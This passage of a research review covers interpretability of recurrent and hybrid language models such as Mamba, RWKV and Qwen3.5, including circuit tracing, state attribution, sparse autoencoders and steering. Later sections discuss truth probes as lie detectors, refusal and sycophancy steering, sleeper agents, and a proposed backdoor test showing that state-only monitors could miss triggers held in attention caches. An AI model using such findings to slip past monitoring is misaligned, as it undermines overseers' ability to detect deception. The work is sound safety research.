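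which measures how strongly the update's output at token $t$ draws on its input at token $s$. It is the nearest thing Mamba has to an attention weight. However, a transformer layer has perhaps a dozen or a few dozen attention patterns, while each Mamba layer has one per channel. Even Mamba-130M has 1,536 channels per layer.

### The indirect-object task in Mamba-370m

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose Mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the indirect-object task well, with about 96% accuracy. Their prompts introduce three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren. Two of them then give something to the third, and the model should supply the third person's name. They found that prompts with two names made the task too simple and gave misleading results.

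They first replaced the input to each layer at each token position, one at a time, with its value from a corrupted prompt. The logit difference changed most at layers 0 and 39. They then set each layer's output to zero in turn. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential, while many of the others mattered much less. By repeatedly removing whichever layer mattered least, they could delete about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 small.

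A layer can be essential because it moves information between tokens or because it re-encodes each token in place. To distinguish these roles, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted values into the convolution of every layer, which blocks both of the layer's routes for moving information between tokens. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They did this separately for each combination of sentence template and corruption. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so its main contribution to this task is probably to re-encode tokens in place.

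This procedure blocks only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. For example, a layer can still pass later tokens the information that the sentence contains three names, because that information is the same in both prompts. The search also adds one layer at a time, so it may miss a smaller set of layers that are useful only together.

The next question was how layer 39 moves the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared what each token added to the layer's state with the state at later tokens. The contributions that lasted came from the token just after each name, such as the comma after "Isaac". Either an earlier layer had already moved the names there, or layer 39's own convolution did it. The convolution has separate weights for the current token and for each preceding one, so they could corrupt these terms individually. The answer changed when they corrupted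 the term that fetches the preceding token's value, at the position after a name. This means that layer 39 itself shifts the names one position forward. (The weights for the token three places back are all zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

If layer 39 reads the names from these shifted positions, overwriting the names there should change the answer. The researchers averaged the input to the state-space update for each name, then subtracted the current name's average and added another's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. This is much better evidence than the similarity between contributions and states, because the intervention changed the output as predicted.

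The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but they worked much less well when swapped between the first and second sentences. The convolution covers too few tokens to create this difference, so some earlier layer must change how the model represents names in the second sentence, where they also appear for the second time.

Automated methods supported the same account. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the fewest connections that gave 85% accuracy, then ran ACDC on the parts inside each layer. The pruned circuit reached 88% on new prompts and kept the one-position shift in layer 39. When they calculated scores separately for each token position, the circuit kept some connections that carry layer 39's output from positions other than the last. Cutting all of these lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to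 83.8%, so nearly all of layer 39's useful output for this task is at the final token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the model shifts names, what layer 15 and the other early layers contribute, or how the layers after 39 turn the final token's contents into a name. They also can't tell whether the first three names carry no information about their position or whether later parts of the model correct that information when it is wrong. Researchers could say which heads in GPT-2 small suppress the repeated name and how. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the layer where Mamba moves the names to the final token, but they didn't show how it rules out the two wrong ones.

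### Induction, one position late

The same shift appears in a simpler behaviour called induction. If a text contains A followed by B, the model predicts B when A appears again. Transformers do this with a previous-token head, which copies information about A to B's position, and an induction head, which attends to that position and copies B.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the counterpart in the 24-layer Mamba-130M. (They are a different group from the one that mapped the indirect-object circuit.) Using path patching, they corrupted each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Layer 17 had the largest effect on the logit for B, layer 20 had a weaker one, and most others had almost none. Of the token inputs to layer 17's state, only the one at the token after B mattered much. Corrupting either A's or B's term in the convolution at that token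 lowered the logit considerably.

The convolution combines A and B one position after B, the layer writes the pair to its state, and the layer retrieves B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. They also saw it in an early look at the indirect-object task, and could not explain it in either case. The convolution already has access to both tokens at B's position, so there is no obvious reason for the delay.

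Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is a fair summary, since both store a pair and look it up by its first member. But the two architectures use different components to do this, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't quantify how similar the circuits are.

One study compared features by training sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and on Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same training data. For each Pythia feature, it found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. A repeat with RWKV, another recurrent architecture, also supported the conclusion that transformers and recurrent models learn similar features. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a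 single token, and two models can share features without combining them in the same way.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison by training small models of several architectures on associative recall. The model sees a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and should answer "3". The main experiment used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the list, then restored clean activations at the input to the second layer, one position at a time. If restoring the activation at the value's position brings back the answer, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, as in induction.

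Transformers passed this test perfectly. The best Mamba model gave the right answer a probability of 90.3% before the corruption and 4.9% after it. Restoring the activations at the value's position raised the probability only to 5.4%, while restoring those at the final position returned it to its original level. Mamba therefore seemed to skip the pairing step and do the whole lookup in its first layer.

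Interventions inside the layer gave a different picture. Ten Mamba models had learned the task to a noticeable degree. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the token after the value, which is also where Mamba-130M stores its pairs. Mamba was pairing keys with values after all, but within a single layer and one position late. An investigator who intervened only between layers, as is common with transformers, would have attributed the wrong algorithm to the model. (Arora and colleagues call Mamba's method induction too, using a broad definition that requires only a pairing step and a retrieval step.)

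Mamba failed to learn associative recall without the convolution, or with one shortened to see only the current token. But it did learn a second task without a convolution, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%. In this task, a grammar generates tree-structured strings, and a key can be any number of tokens away from its value. This time, restoring the value's position brought back most of the performance, so the model had learned two-layer induction much as a transformer does. A recurrent state therefore doesn't necessarily lead to the off-by-one shift. The shift may also be absent from newer models such as Mamba-3, which can do without the short convolution.

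### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Recalling facts learned in training is a different problem, because the answer isn't in the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They ran prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with another, such as Pelé, and then restored one residual-stream vector at a time to its original value. Across 400 facts, restoring a vector in Mamba brought back the original answer mainly at the same two sites as in transformers: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers.

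Mamba resembles transformers less closely inside the layers. In transformers, attention outputs matter mostly at the late site and MLP outputs at the early one. The output of Mamba's state-space update behaved like attention, but no part of the Mamba layer had strong effects only at the early site. Blocking the final projection $W_o$ did more damage than blocking any other part tested, but everything the layer computes passes through $W_o$, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

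Sharma and colleagues also tried ROME, the fact-editing method, on the three large projection matrices of each layer. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the model gave the new answer, whether it also did so for paraphrases, and whether its answers about related facts stayed the same. Edits to any of the three matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers, and $W_o$ gave the best results. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution often did not carry over to paraphrases.

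Researchers trace how a fact travels from the subject to the answer in a transformer by cutting the attention from one token to another. Sharma and colleagues found this difficult in Mamba, because the convolution and a nonlinear function mix neighbouring tokens before the state receives them. Instead they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which stops the layer from passing anything specific about that token to any later one. Doing this to the subject's tokens in layers 43 to 48 sharply reduced the probability of the right answer. The intervention can't show whether the information went directly to the last token or through tokens in between.

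Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual connections by setting the token-to-token weight $M_{t,s}$ to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. They tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models of several sizes, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and GPT-2, on 672 facts that all the compared models got right. In every model, the right answer became less likely when they cut the connection from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle. This extends the main finding about fact recall to a much larger fully recurrent model.

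GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, but the Mamba models did not. Endy and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that attention tends to concentrate on the first token when its weights must sum to one, a constraint Mamba doesn't have.

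Sharma and colleagues' concern about the convolution still applies to these results. Cutting the connection from "Jordan" to "played" removes the term for Jordan's position, but the convolution has also copied some information about "Jordan" into the term for the next position. If a layer stores subjects one position late, as layer 39 of Mamba-370m does with names, the cut misses the main route, and the information would seem to come from a relation word. This might explain part of the Mamba models' dependence on relation words in later layers. Cutting the connections from the subject's position and the next one together would test this.

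Endy and colleagues found that cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of a Mamba-1 model raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They leave explaining this to future work. The result is hard to interpret because the test contained only facts that the model already got right, so an intervention that merely raised the probability of the model's top answer would have looked the same. Repeating the experiment on questions that the model gets wrong would show whether the intervention favors the right answer or just the top one.

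They also sorted the channels in each layer by how fast their fixed weights make them lose information. Cutting the subject's connection to the last token in only the slowest third of channels had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the fastest third had little or none. Researchers can use the weights alone to narrow down which channels carry a subject's information forward. But this sorting ignores the input-dependent step size, so a channel classed as slow can still lose information quickly on some tokens.

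### The division of labour in hybrids

In a hybrid model, information can also move between tokens through attention, so researchers want to know what each type of layer does. Zeng and colleagues describe an account by Bick and colleagues (2025) in which retrieval from the prompt depends on a few "gather-and-aggregate" heads. A gathering step collects information locally, and an aggregating step retrieves it. In hybrids, the attention layers do the aggregating.

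If only a few heads retrieve information, a designer can keep full attention for those and use a method that needs less compute for the rest. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified the heads in the transformer Qwen3-1.7B that mattered most for retrieval and replaced the others with linear attention, a family of recurrent layers that includes Gated DeltaNet. With seven linear heads for each full-attention head, their model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid that alternated whole layers at a ratio of three to one. This is a practical use of component-level analysis, although the benefit is efficiency rather than safety.

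Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers do more than gather information. In their dictionary task, the block whose transplanted output redirects Qwen3.5-9B's answer comes just before layer 19, an attention layer. The answer first appears at layer 19. When they cut the model off after each layer in turn, its answers were no better than guessing until they included that layer.

The block could affect either layer 19's query at the final position or its keys at the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues computed layer 19's attention with a query from a run without the block and keys from a normal run, then did the reverse. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the layer favoured the right entry. This value fell from 5.45 in the normal run to 1.36 with the altered query, but only to 4.80 with the altered keys. So the recurrent block mainly builds the query, and attention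 does the lookup. Gather-and-aggregate has no counterpart to this first step.

The block builds the query from its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with different questions up to the second-to-last token, then copied the states of the block's three layers from one run to the other. The model then gave the answer to the prompt the states came from 99% of the time. Copying the states of either of two earlier blocks had no effect, and neither did giving the block the other prompt's input at the final position. This shows that patching a recurrent state can work in a released model with 9 billion parameters. However, transplanting the output of any single layer in the block never changed the answer, so patching with a finer division would have failed.

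The researchers also moved the block between model families. They removed the two corresponding blocks from a 7-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model, which uses Mamba-2 layers, and inserted the Qwen block in both places, with linear maps to translate between the models' activations. Granite answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with none when the blocks were missing and 14% when a linear map alone replaced them. The reverse transfer worked poorly. With later layers cut off so that they could not compensate, Qwen reached 46% with Granite's blocks, 35% with no block and 75% with its own block. The success in one direction suggests that separately trained models with different update rules can learn compatible solutions, at least for looking up one word in a list of eight pairs.

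The circuit is harder to find in larger models. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one recurrent block guides all the main attention layers that do the lookup. In the 27-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions, different blocks guide different attention layers. No single-block transplant redirected the answer in these models, but transplanting several blocks together did so in 98% and 75% of cases, respectively. Removing those blocks lowered the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 34%, but the 27-billion-parameter model still got every answer right. An auditor transplanting one block at a time in the 27-billion-parameter model would have found nothing, and removing the whole group would have suggested that the blocks don't matter.

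## Reading and changing the recurrent state

When Zeng and colleagues copied recurrent states from one run of Qwen3.5-9B into another, the model answered the question from the first run's prompt. This shows that the states carry the question, but it doesn't show what else they hold or in what form. A recurrent state is harder to decompose than a transformer's cache because every token adds to the same numbers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head of a Gated DeltaNet layer has a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, and after a thousand tokens, any one of them may combine contributions from all thousand.

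### Writing a recurrence as attention

Because the update is linear, one can calculate how much each token contributes. Take a state that consists of a single number and keeps 90% of its value at every step, so that $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, and let the output $y_t$ be the state itself. Starting from zero and substituting each step into the next gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&1&0\\0.81&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

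Each row lists how much every token so far contributes to one output, much like a row of an attention pattern. A token ten steps back has a weight of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and one fifty steps back has a weight of about 0.005.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the same kind of matrix for Mamba, where the decay changes from token to token. Its entries are the token-to-token weights $M_{t,s}$ that Endy and colleagues set to zero in their knockout experiments. Writing out Mamba's coefficients for one channel, whose state has $N$ numbers, gives

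$$M_{t,s} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (W_C\mathbf{x}_t)_n \; e^{A_n(\Delta_{s+1}+\cdots+\Delta_t)} \; \Delta_s (W_B\mathbf{x}_s)_n.$$

The first factor depends only on the later token and acts like a query, and the last depends only on the earlier token and acts like a key. The exponential between them has no counterpart in ordinary attention, because it depends on every token from $s+1$ to $t$. If $A_n = -1$ and each of ten tokens has a step size of 0.105, the exponential is 0.35, as in the simple example. If one of the ten has a step size of 3, the exponential drops to 0.02, so a single token can nearly erase what came before it.

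Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so a weight of 0.35 does not represent 35% of a total.

Each channel has its own matrix, so Ali and colleagues average over all channels to get one map per layer. But if one channel has a weight of 0.5 for a token and another has −0.5, their average is zero even though both channels use the token.

Ali and colleagues tested the maps mostly on image classifiers. They ranked the parts of each picture by relevance, blacked them out from the most relevant down, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which should be small if the ranking is good. With the unprocessed maps, the area was 17.3% for Mamba and 20.7% for a transformer. With a more elaborate method that also uses gradients, the transformer did slightly better (15.4% against 16.6%). When they removed the least relevant parts first, so that a large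 area was better, the transformer's maps scored better under every method. They note that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out parts, and they don't use the scores to rank the architectures. The results do show that the hidden matrices contain usable information about which parts of an input matter.

### What the matrix leaves out

The hidden matrix describes the state-space update but not the rest of the Mamba block. In a follow-up by the same three researchers, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the short convolution, the nonlinear function after it and the gate. For each channel, the fuller matrix is a product of four:

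$$H = G\,M\,Z\,K.$$

$K$ mixes each token with its three predecessors, as the convolution does. $Z$ accounts for the nonlinear function, $\text{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, by holding the multiplier $\sigma(u)$, which is between 0 and 1. $M$ is the hidden matrix from before, and $G$ applies the gate. In tests on images and text, the fuller matrices gave better explanations than the original ones. The researchers also derived similar matrices for RWKV and for Griffin, another recurrent architecture.

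Including the convolution affects attribution when there is an off-by-one shift. If a layer stores "Isaac" at the comma that follows it, the original matrix attributes the information to the comma, but the fuller one attributes the part that came from "Isaac" to "Isaac".

Even the fuller matrix is valid only for the prompt that produced it, because changing a token also changes $G$, $M$ and $Z$. Like an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns, it doesn't show why the coefficients had the values they did. Suppose a token writes nothing to the state but has a very large step size. It erases what earlier tokens wrote to the state, which may determine the answer, yet its own weight in $M$ is zero at every later position.

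*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines thousands of channels into one score per pair of tokens. It computes the vector that each earlier token contributes to the layer's output at a later token, and uses the length of that vector as the score, so opposite signs in two channels no longer cancel.

For this to work, the contributions must add up to the layer's actual output, and SiLU prevents that. The convolution mixes up to four tokens, and SiLU then acts on the total. If one token contributes 2 and another −2, the total is 0 and SiLU returns 0. If SiLU is applied to each part separately, it returns 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. LaTIM applies SiLU to the parts anyway, because this gave a smaller error than the other approximations the researchers tried. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, their error measure still rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to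 0.57 in the last third.

Taking SiLU out of the model and training it further removed the error completely. Translation quality was almost unchanged (83.3 instead of 83.4 on a standard score), and so was the accuracy of the maps. A developer who is willing to change the model can do this, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine the model as it is.

Pitorro and Treviso tested the maps on small models they had trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map should connect each copied token to its original or a close neighbour. They scored the maps by average precision, which is 1 if a map ranks all the right pairs above the others. For Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the hidden attention matrices. For the original Mamba, the best version of LaTIM scored only 0.47, compared with 0.36 for the hidden attention matrices.

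They also fine-tuned models to translate and checked whether the maps linked each English word to the right German one. At each method's best layer, the alignment error for the smaller Mamba was 0.46 with LaTIM and 0.84 with hidden attention. But when all layers were combined into one map, LaTIM's error was 0.68, and MambaLRP, an older method, did better with 0.50.

All of these scores compare the map with what a person expects the model to do. An accurate map could score badly if the model copies or translates in an unexpected way. A more convincing test would be to remove the contributions that LaTIM ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than when others are removed.

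The maps can still suggest why a model fails. Pitorro and Treviso gave the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 several keys, each paired with a number, and asked for the number stored under "itchy-obligation". It gave the wrong number, and the map showed no consistent focus on the right key. This suggests a retrieval failure, which an intervention on the state could test.

### Learned features of the state and the stream

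A map of tokens shows where information came from but not what it is about. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help with the second question, but the usual kind decomposes vectors, and the state of a Gated DeltaNet head is a matrix. Each token changes this matrix by writing a product $\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ of a key and a value. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an SAE on these states, with features that are also products of two vectors. Each feature therefore needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384, and it has the right form to replace a single write.

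Young tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B by removing a token's write and inserting the most active feature $p_i r_i^{\top}$ with its strength $f_i$:

$$S_t \leftarrow S_t - \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top} + f_i\, p_i r_i^{\top}.$$

At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the model's output was closer to normal with the feature than with the write deleted. A random feature of the same strength usually moved the output further from normal than deletion did, so the learned direction matters.

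Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though, and the margin varied by layer. The median disturbance with the feature was 37% of the disturbance from deletion in layer 9, but more than 70% in layers 1 and 17. The special form of the features also wasn't essential in layer 9 of Qwen. An ordinary SAE trained on the flattened state did equally well there, with each feature reduced to the nearest product of two vectors. In Mamba-2, whose writes have a different form, features of the matching form beat this baseline, by 83% to 76%.

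At the one head tested in Qwen3.5-4B, replacing what the model writes with a feature beat deleting it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the SAE for this larger model reconstructed the state more accurately than the SAE for the smaller model. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature can replace what the model writes.

Some of the features have plausible descriptions. One is active on fragments of proper nouns that the text has just introduced, and another on punctuation next to numbers in lists. But when Young retrained the SAE from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the features had a close match in the other runs. An auditor probably couldn't reuse a catalogue of features from one run for the next, so it would be a mistake to treat each feature as a fixed part of the model.

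*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), makes a much broader claim, that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130m have a strong counterpart in the transformer Pythia-70m. These features come from the residual stream halfway through each model, not from the recurrent state. Using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, the researchers matched each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that was most often active on the same tokens. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was.

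The best scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. After seeing this range, Nagaraj and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.35 and called features that scored above it "aligned". The cutoff isn't demanding, since two features that are each active on 100 tokens reach it if they share 52 of them. Chance alone can nearly produce such a score. If two unrelated features are each active on half of all tokens, both will be active on about a quarter of tokens and at least one on three quarters, which gives 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. Without one, the scores don't distinguish similar features from features that are merely active very often.

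The two SAEs also differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Pythia's larger set gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match, which raises the scores. Mamba's smaller set may also combine unrelated patterns in one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues found a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in Spanish text, while its Pythia match responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba merges such details to save room in its state, but an SAE with too few features could produce the same effect in any model. The earlier comparison of Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M is better evidence for shared features because it also measured how well two Pythia models matched each other.

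### Reading predictions and true answers from the stream

Some methods don't need access to the recurrent state, because anything a layer reads from its state must enter the residual stream before later layers can use it. Paulo and colleagues tested two such methods on recurrent models.

The *logit lens* takes the stream at an intermediate layer and passes it straight to the final normalization and the unembedding, as if the remaining layers did not exist. It thus gives the model's provisional prediction at that depth. Intermediate layers may use a different format from the last one, so the *tuned lens* first applies a learned linear map and offset:

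$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

Paulo and colleagues trained a tuned lens, with one map per layer, to match the model's final output in Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV model with 3 billion. As in transformers, it was more accurate than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the tuned lens tends to return the current input token instead of predicting the next one, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

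A lens shows what the model is about to output, which is of little use if the output is false. Paulo and colleagues addressed that case by using probes on their "Alice" and "Bob" models. In the hardest test, they trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob". This resembles a situation where developers can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

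The best probe on Mamba measures how far an activation lies along the line between the average "true" and "false" activations. It averaged an AUROC of 0.78 across eleven kinds of question. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. The same probe averaged 0.75 on BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data.

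Despite its average score, the probe failed completely on some tasks. It scored 0.98 on text sentiment but only 0.49 on modular arithmetic and 0.52 on squaring numbers. On modular arithmetic, the Mamba model's own answers to hard "Alice" questions were hardly better (0.59), so there may have been little knowledge to find. But its answers about squares scored 0.77, so the probe missed something the model could work out. Someone using this probe as a lie detector would get no warning that it did not work on such questions.

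Paulo and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It records the probes' usual outputs across all layers on easy "Alice" questions, then flags any prompt whose probe outputs are far from that pattern. It averaged up to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM at telling hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones. The version that averaged 0.82 on Mamba scored 0.97 on subtraction and 0.65 on science questions.

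These results are encouraging for monitoring recurrent models, because the methods needed almost no adaptation and worked about as well as on a transformer. As with the sleeper agents, though, success on models trained to respond to a fixed cue may not carry over to deception that arises on its own.

### Steering through activations and through the state

Paulo and colleagues also tried contrastive activation addition on recurrent models, and added a version that steers the state. If $s_\ell$ is the state of layer $\ell$ and $z$ is a behaviour such as sycophancy, the state vector is

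$$v_{\text{state}} = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{not } z].$$

They computed the averages from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. Each question appeared twice, once with an answer that matched the behaviour and once with an answer that went against it. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

They first steered through the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Both figures are optimistic because they come from the best layer for each steering strength. They also concern different behaviours, so they are weak evidence that Mamba is harder to steer, although it did respond somewhat less for many of the behaviours.

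Steering had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal, although Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models. The recurrent architecture is probably not the reason, because the effect was just as weak in BTLM, a transformer. A better explanation may be the chat data used for fine-tuning or the multiple-choice format, since choosing between "A" and "B" in a question about refusing is a different task from refusing a harmful request.

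Among the larger models, RWKV-v5 with 7 billion parameters responded less than Llama-2-7b-chat to steering for these two behaviours. The training differed here too, because Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV themselves but used Meta's finished chat model for Llama. RWKV's response was also steadier, whereas stronger steering sometimes had less effect than weaker steering in Llama.

Steering through the state also changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Steering through both the state and the stream usually had slightly more effect than using one, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that adding a vector to the stream already changes the state, because later layers write what they receive from the stream into their own states. Part of the shortfall is also arithmetic. If two independent interventions each raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, adding their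 effects on the logits raises it to 0.78, whereas adding the two increases in probability would give 0.80.

Activation steering changes the activations at every token, but Paulo and colleagues also tried changing the recurrent state only once, at the last token before the answer. When they asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and added to its state the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", the model wrote the story in French.

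A single change to the state should fade as the rest of the state does. A change $\delta$ made after token $t_0$ leaves $(A_t \cdots A_{t_0+1})\,\delta$ in the state after token $t$, if the change does not affect the coefficients. With a decay of 0.9 per token, less than 1% of it remains after fifty tokens. If the model is still writing in French by then, the change may have affected parts of the state that decay more slowly. Or it may only have produced the first few French words, after which the model continued in the language it had started. Subtracting what remains of the change after ten tokens would show which explanation is right.

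The same formula gives the term to subtract when removing one token from a linear state. In Mamba, removing token $s$ from the state after token $t$ means subtracting $(A_t \cdots A_{s+1})B_s x_s$. The result is exact for that layer if its inputs stay fixed, but token $s$ may also have affected those inputs through earlier layers. Deleting the token's entries from a transformer's cache has the same limitation.

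### Choosing what to write

Instead of averaging over examples, Young calculated which write to a Gated DeltaNet state should make a chosen word more likely. Slightly simplified, the predicted change in a word's logit after an extra write $k v^{\top}$ is

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} \approx G\,(k^{\top}q)\,(v^{\top}u).$$

$G$ is the product of the forget gates between the write and the read. The second factor measures how well the written key matches the later query $q$, and the third measures how far the written value points in the direction $u$ that raises the word's logit. The formula leaves out Gated DeltaNet's erasing step, so it is accurate only if later tokens' keys are nearly orthogonal to $k$.

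For eight features at one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula closely predicted the measured changes (median $R^2 = 0.98$). On Mamba-2 and a head of Qwen3.5-4B, it was less accurate than guessing the average change. When Young used it to design new writes for the 0.8B model, the logit moved in the right direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change were only weakly related.

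Young then tried to get a chosen word into the model's next 20 tokens by writing at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 100% in 300 trials. Over all 1,200 trials, which also included frequent words, rare words and words related in meaning, it rose from 8.3% to 25%. Since 25% of 1,200 is 300, every success came from the first group. Doubling the strength made the results worse. The same kind of edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

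A separate experiment on Qwen3.5-4B strengthened features associated with the ends of sentences. At one strength, the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, but at twice that strength it fell only to 13.4. A similar attempt at a different head to change how often the model used proper nouns had no effect.

To Young's knowledge, the word edits are the first steering of this kind of memory in a recurrent or hybrid model. Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba and RWKV through their states in 2024. Young's newer contribution is using a formula to choose what to write to the state and being able to predict the effect, at least in one small model. Changing a word or the number of line breaks is still far from changing whether a model refuses a request.

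### Amplifying a supposed bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, argue that Mamba forces too much information through a few "activation subspaces", and that multiplying these by a constant relieves the bottleneck. They report that this improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without further training.

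To locate the bottleneck in Mamba-130M, they broke each layer's parameters into sparsely used parts and looked for a layer with unusual statistics. Layer 20 stood out, partly because removing it changed the output far more than removing layer 19 or 21. Within layer 20, they started from 768 subspaces, which appear to be single coordinates of the activations. They kept the 668 that varied most across inputs, then set each to zero in turn to measure how much worse the model predicted the next token. They multiplied the 435 most important subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose these factors by trial on a large text collection.

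The selection kept 87% of the subspaces, and the intervention amplified 77% of them. Layer 20 may still limit the model's performance, but the intervention looks more like amplifying most of a layer than widening a narrow bottleneck.

The reported gains are also inconsistent. For Mamba, Sunku Mohan and colleagues give an average improvement of 23.32% over the six benchmarks, yet say that the biggest was 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. The two figures may use different scales, but an average can't exceed the largest value on the same scale. Their own comparison of different targets shows no gain on IFEval at all:

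| What they amplified | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5% |
| Selected subspaces in layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Selected subspaces in layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Selected subspaces in layer 21 | 59.0% |
| Random subspaces in layer 20 | 67.0% |
| All subspaces in layer 20 equally | 61.5% |
| High-variance subspaces in layer 20 | 33.5% |

The comparison shows that the choice of target matters, because the other choices all reduced accuracy. Amplifying the chosen target did no harm, but the comparison doesn't show that it helped. The last row is also puzzling, since the researchers had selected their own subspaces for high variance.

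Results on other tests are more favourable. Steering raised the smallest model's score for finding a sentence hidden in a longer text from 84% to 92%, and its score for answering questions from 66.7% to 76%. However, the long-context tests used short texts. The researchers cut the documents in LongBench v2 to 256 tokens, and the unmodified 130-million-parameter model already scored 100% on it, so steering could not raise its score.

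As a further check, Sunku Mohan and colleagues trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch, and it did better on several benchmarks. They made seven changes at once, including updating the state at different speeds and adding some attention, and they acknowledge that they didn't test the changes separately. The improvement therefore can't confirm that the bottleneck in layer 20 was the cause.

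The six main benchmarks measure capability in answering questions, reasoning, following instructions and using long texts. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better, but the study doesn't measure this. Sunku Mohan and colleagues warn that manipulating internal representations could amplify fraudulent or biased behaviour.

Paulo and colleagues' experiments are more directly relevant to safety, because they tested refusal, sycophancy and false answers. But their models had no more than 7 billion parameters, and none was a hybrid. A hybrid can store a harmful request in its attention cache as well as in its recurrent states, so a method that steers or monitors only the states could miss it. To find out how much that matters, one could train a hybrid to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, then replace the trigger's traces in the states, in the cache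 and in both, and compare how often the model still misbehaves.

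## Networks whose recurrence is nonlinear

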